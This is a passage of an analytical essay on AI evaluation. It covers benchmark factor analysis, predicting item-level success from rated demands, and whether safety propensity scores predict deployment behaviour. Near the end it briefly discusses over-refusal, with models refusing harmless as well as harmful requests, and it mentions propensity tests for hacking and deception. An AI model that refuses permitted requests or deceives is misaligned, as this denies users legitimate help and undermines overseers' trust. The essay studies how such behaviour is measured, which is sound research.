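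Shared training data could also make scores rise together. If several developers buy the same collection of solved problems, their models may improve on mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks without acquiring a general ability. Researchers can't rule this out from correlations between final scores. They would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the collection and compare the results.

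Related models also make the numbers harder to interpret. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, so it contained far fewer independent cases than models. The largest factor's share also depended on how often each model appeared, and it rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each.

The choice of tests also affects the factor. All 19 tasks in Kearns's data were multiple choice, so skill with that format could contribute to every score. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. The studies used different models and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so neither number is simply a count of language models' abilities.

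A common factor therefore supports a limited prediction. If a new benchmark and new models resemble the old ones, the results will probably follow the same pattern. The correlations alone don't show that the pattern has a single cause, because they don't rule out the other explanations.

### When structure and prediction disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step use of software tools. Zhu asked whether they measure an "economic" ability distinct from general skill at tests, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

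In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. Random numbers produce small factors by chance, so Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than nearly all the corresponding factors in random data. The second factor had a value of 0.91, below the required 1.57. By this rule, the twelve benchmarks share one factor, and the economic benchmarks don't form a separate one.

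Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors, estimated without the hidden benchmark, accounted for 80.8%. The reduction in squared error was small (0.037), but its 95% interval (0.019 to 0.055) excluded zero.

The two tests require different amounts of evidence. A second ability that makes a small difference may not produce a large enough factor in 96 cases, but it can still improve predictions slightly. The improvement appeared with linear equations but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less well in both versions.

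Even if the improvement is real, it isn't evidence of an economic ability. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could help predict it. Hiding all four together would have been a better test of whether academic benchmarks miss something about paid work.

The plain average accounted for over three quarters of the variation on benchmarks that it left out, even though its definition includes no hidden ability. Defenders of the broad summary view can cite this result. They still need to explain why the average predicts so well, but its predictive success alone doesn't require them to accept that a property lies behind the scores.

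### Predicting single items from their demands

A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show which questions it will get wrong. An average of 80% implies the same chance of success on an easy question as on a very hard one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on this by rating what each question demands before checking whether models can answer it. This is close to what the dispositional account recommends.

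The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and examples for every level. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus after discussing their differences. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

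A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that placed no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator added many copies of the hardest questions to the test, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

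The ratings also suggest why benchmarks with different names are hard to tell apart. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time varied so little in their demands that they could hardly separate stronger models from weaker ones.

Zhou and colleagues then predicted whether each of 15 models would answer particular questions correctly. For each model, they trained a program on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them, then tested it on others. They compared it with a version of Llama trained to predict success from the text of the question. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

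| Questions used for the test | AUC from rated demands | AUC from question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower |

The ratings predicted results no better than the text did on familiar tasks, but they lost less of their predictive value on unfamiliar ones. One would expect this if the ratings capture what makes questions hard and the text-based program relies partly on details of particular benchmarks. Predictions on new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, for which the data contained too few hard questions. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the existing questions would probably be even less informative about them.

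Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks and link it to a model's strengths and weaknesses. The evidence that it predicts performance is better than the evidence for that link. The program that makes the predictions takes ratings of a question's demands as input, not the model's 18 abilities, so its success doesn't establish that the model has 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the ratings predict performance about as well.

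Some of the ratings cover how unusual a question is, how long it would take a person to answer, and how easy the answer is to guess, none of which is a cognitive ability. A model may do well on a common question because the answer was in its training data, and the program can learn this pattern without distinguishing memory from skill.

The results are still hard to reconcile with the strict summary view. The raters described the questions without using the models' answers, and their descriptions helped predict results on benchmarks that were not used to train the program. Someone who holds the broad view can accept this, since the program is a rule that connects features of questions with success rates. But the rule has to include what a question demands, which a list of past scores doesn't contain.

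### From many models to one

A factor describes how models differ from one another, so it may not describe how any one of them works. Suppose coding and translation scores are almost perfectly correlated across ten models. A developer trains one of the models further on code alone. Its coding score rises from 60 to 70, but its translation score falls from 63 to 58. The correlation across the ten models was real, but it did not show that improving one model's coding would improve its translation.

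Correlations also miss abilities that all the models share. Every leading language model can read simple English sentences, so they would all score about 100% on a test of this. Because the scores would barely vary, the ability wouldn't appear in any factor, although the models use it on nearly every benchmark. Desai and colleagues had a good reason to drop benchmarks that barely separated the models, but as a result their factors describe only how the models differ.

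Conversely, a single factor can combine abilities that separate when developers change how they build models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas training models to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in fairly small ones. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rank models similarly. Both findings can be right if developers usually make models larger and better at reasoning at the same time. A small model with a lot of reasoning training would then be one of the few cases where the two abilities visibly differ.

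Zhou and colleagues avoid one problem with factors by estimating each model's abilities from its own results, so the estimates don't change when other models are added to the study. But the estimates don't show how a model produces its answers, because a success rate at each level of demand describes only the model's behaviour.

### Do propensity scores predict behaviour elsewhere?

Most of this evidence concerns capabilities. Kearns notes that his 19 tasks don't assess safety, and Zhou and colleagues predict only whether answers are correct. To show that a propensity score predicts behaviour, researchers would have to score many models in one set of scenarios and then record what the same models do in other scenarios or in ordinary use.

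Desai and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Their one encouraging result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A refusal score therefore predicts behaviour on tests designed for a different purpose. A general readiness to refuse would explain both results. If that is the explanation, "refusal" would be a misleading name for good judgement about harm, because a model could do well on the harmful requests by refusing almost everything.

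In many of their other comparisons, a model's rank on one benchmark of refusal or bias poorly predicted its rank on another with the same label. These benchmarks tested single exchanges in which a model answered one prompt, so the results don't establish how well such scores would predict the behavior of an agent that works for hours with access to files and the internet.

How two agents compare on one test may not predict how they compare on another. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's hacking test but worse in AISI's simulation. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary use. But two unrelated tests would rank a pair of models in the same order half the time by chance, so the agreement between the hacking test and the replay is very weak evidence that they measure a lasting propensity.

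Replays and simulations can differ from real use as well. Caban cites an experiment in which AI agents handled shop customers' requests. Their success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. With simulated customers, the agents did worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than they did with real people. The experiment measured success, not misconduct, but many propensity tests also rely on simulated people and systems.

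None of these studies compares models' propensity scores with records of what the models later did in deployment, so they offer little evidence that the scores predict deployment behavior. A developer could begin to test this by recording each model's score before release and comparing it with the rate of serious incidents afterwards. The comparison would need a large sample, since serious incidents may be very rare.

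The developer would also have to check that the propensity score improved on predictions made from a capability score alone. Suppose models with low deception scores caused fewer incidents, but were also the most capable models and made fewer mistakes of every kind. The deception score would predict the incidents correctly, but the developer still wouldn't know whether it measured a tendency to deceive.
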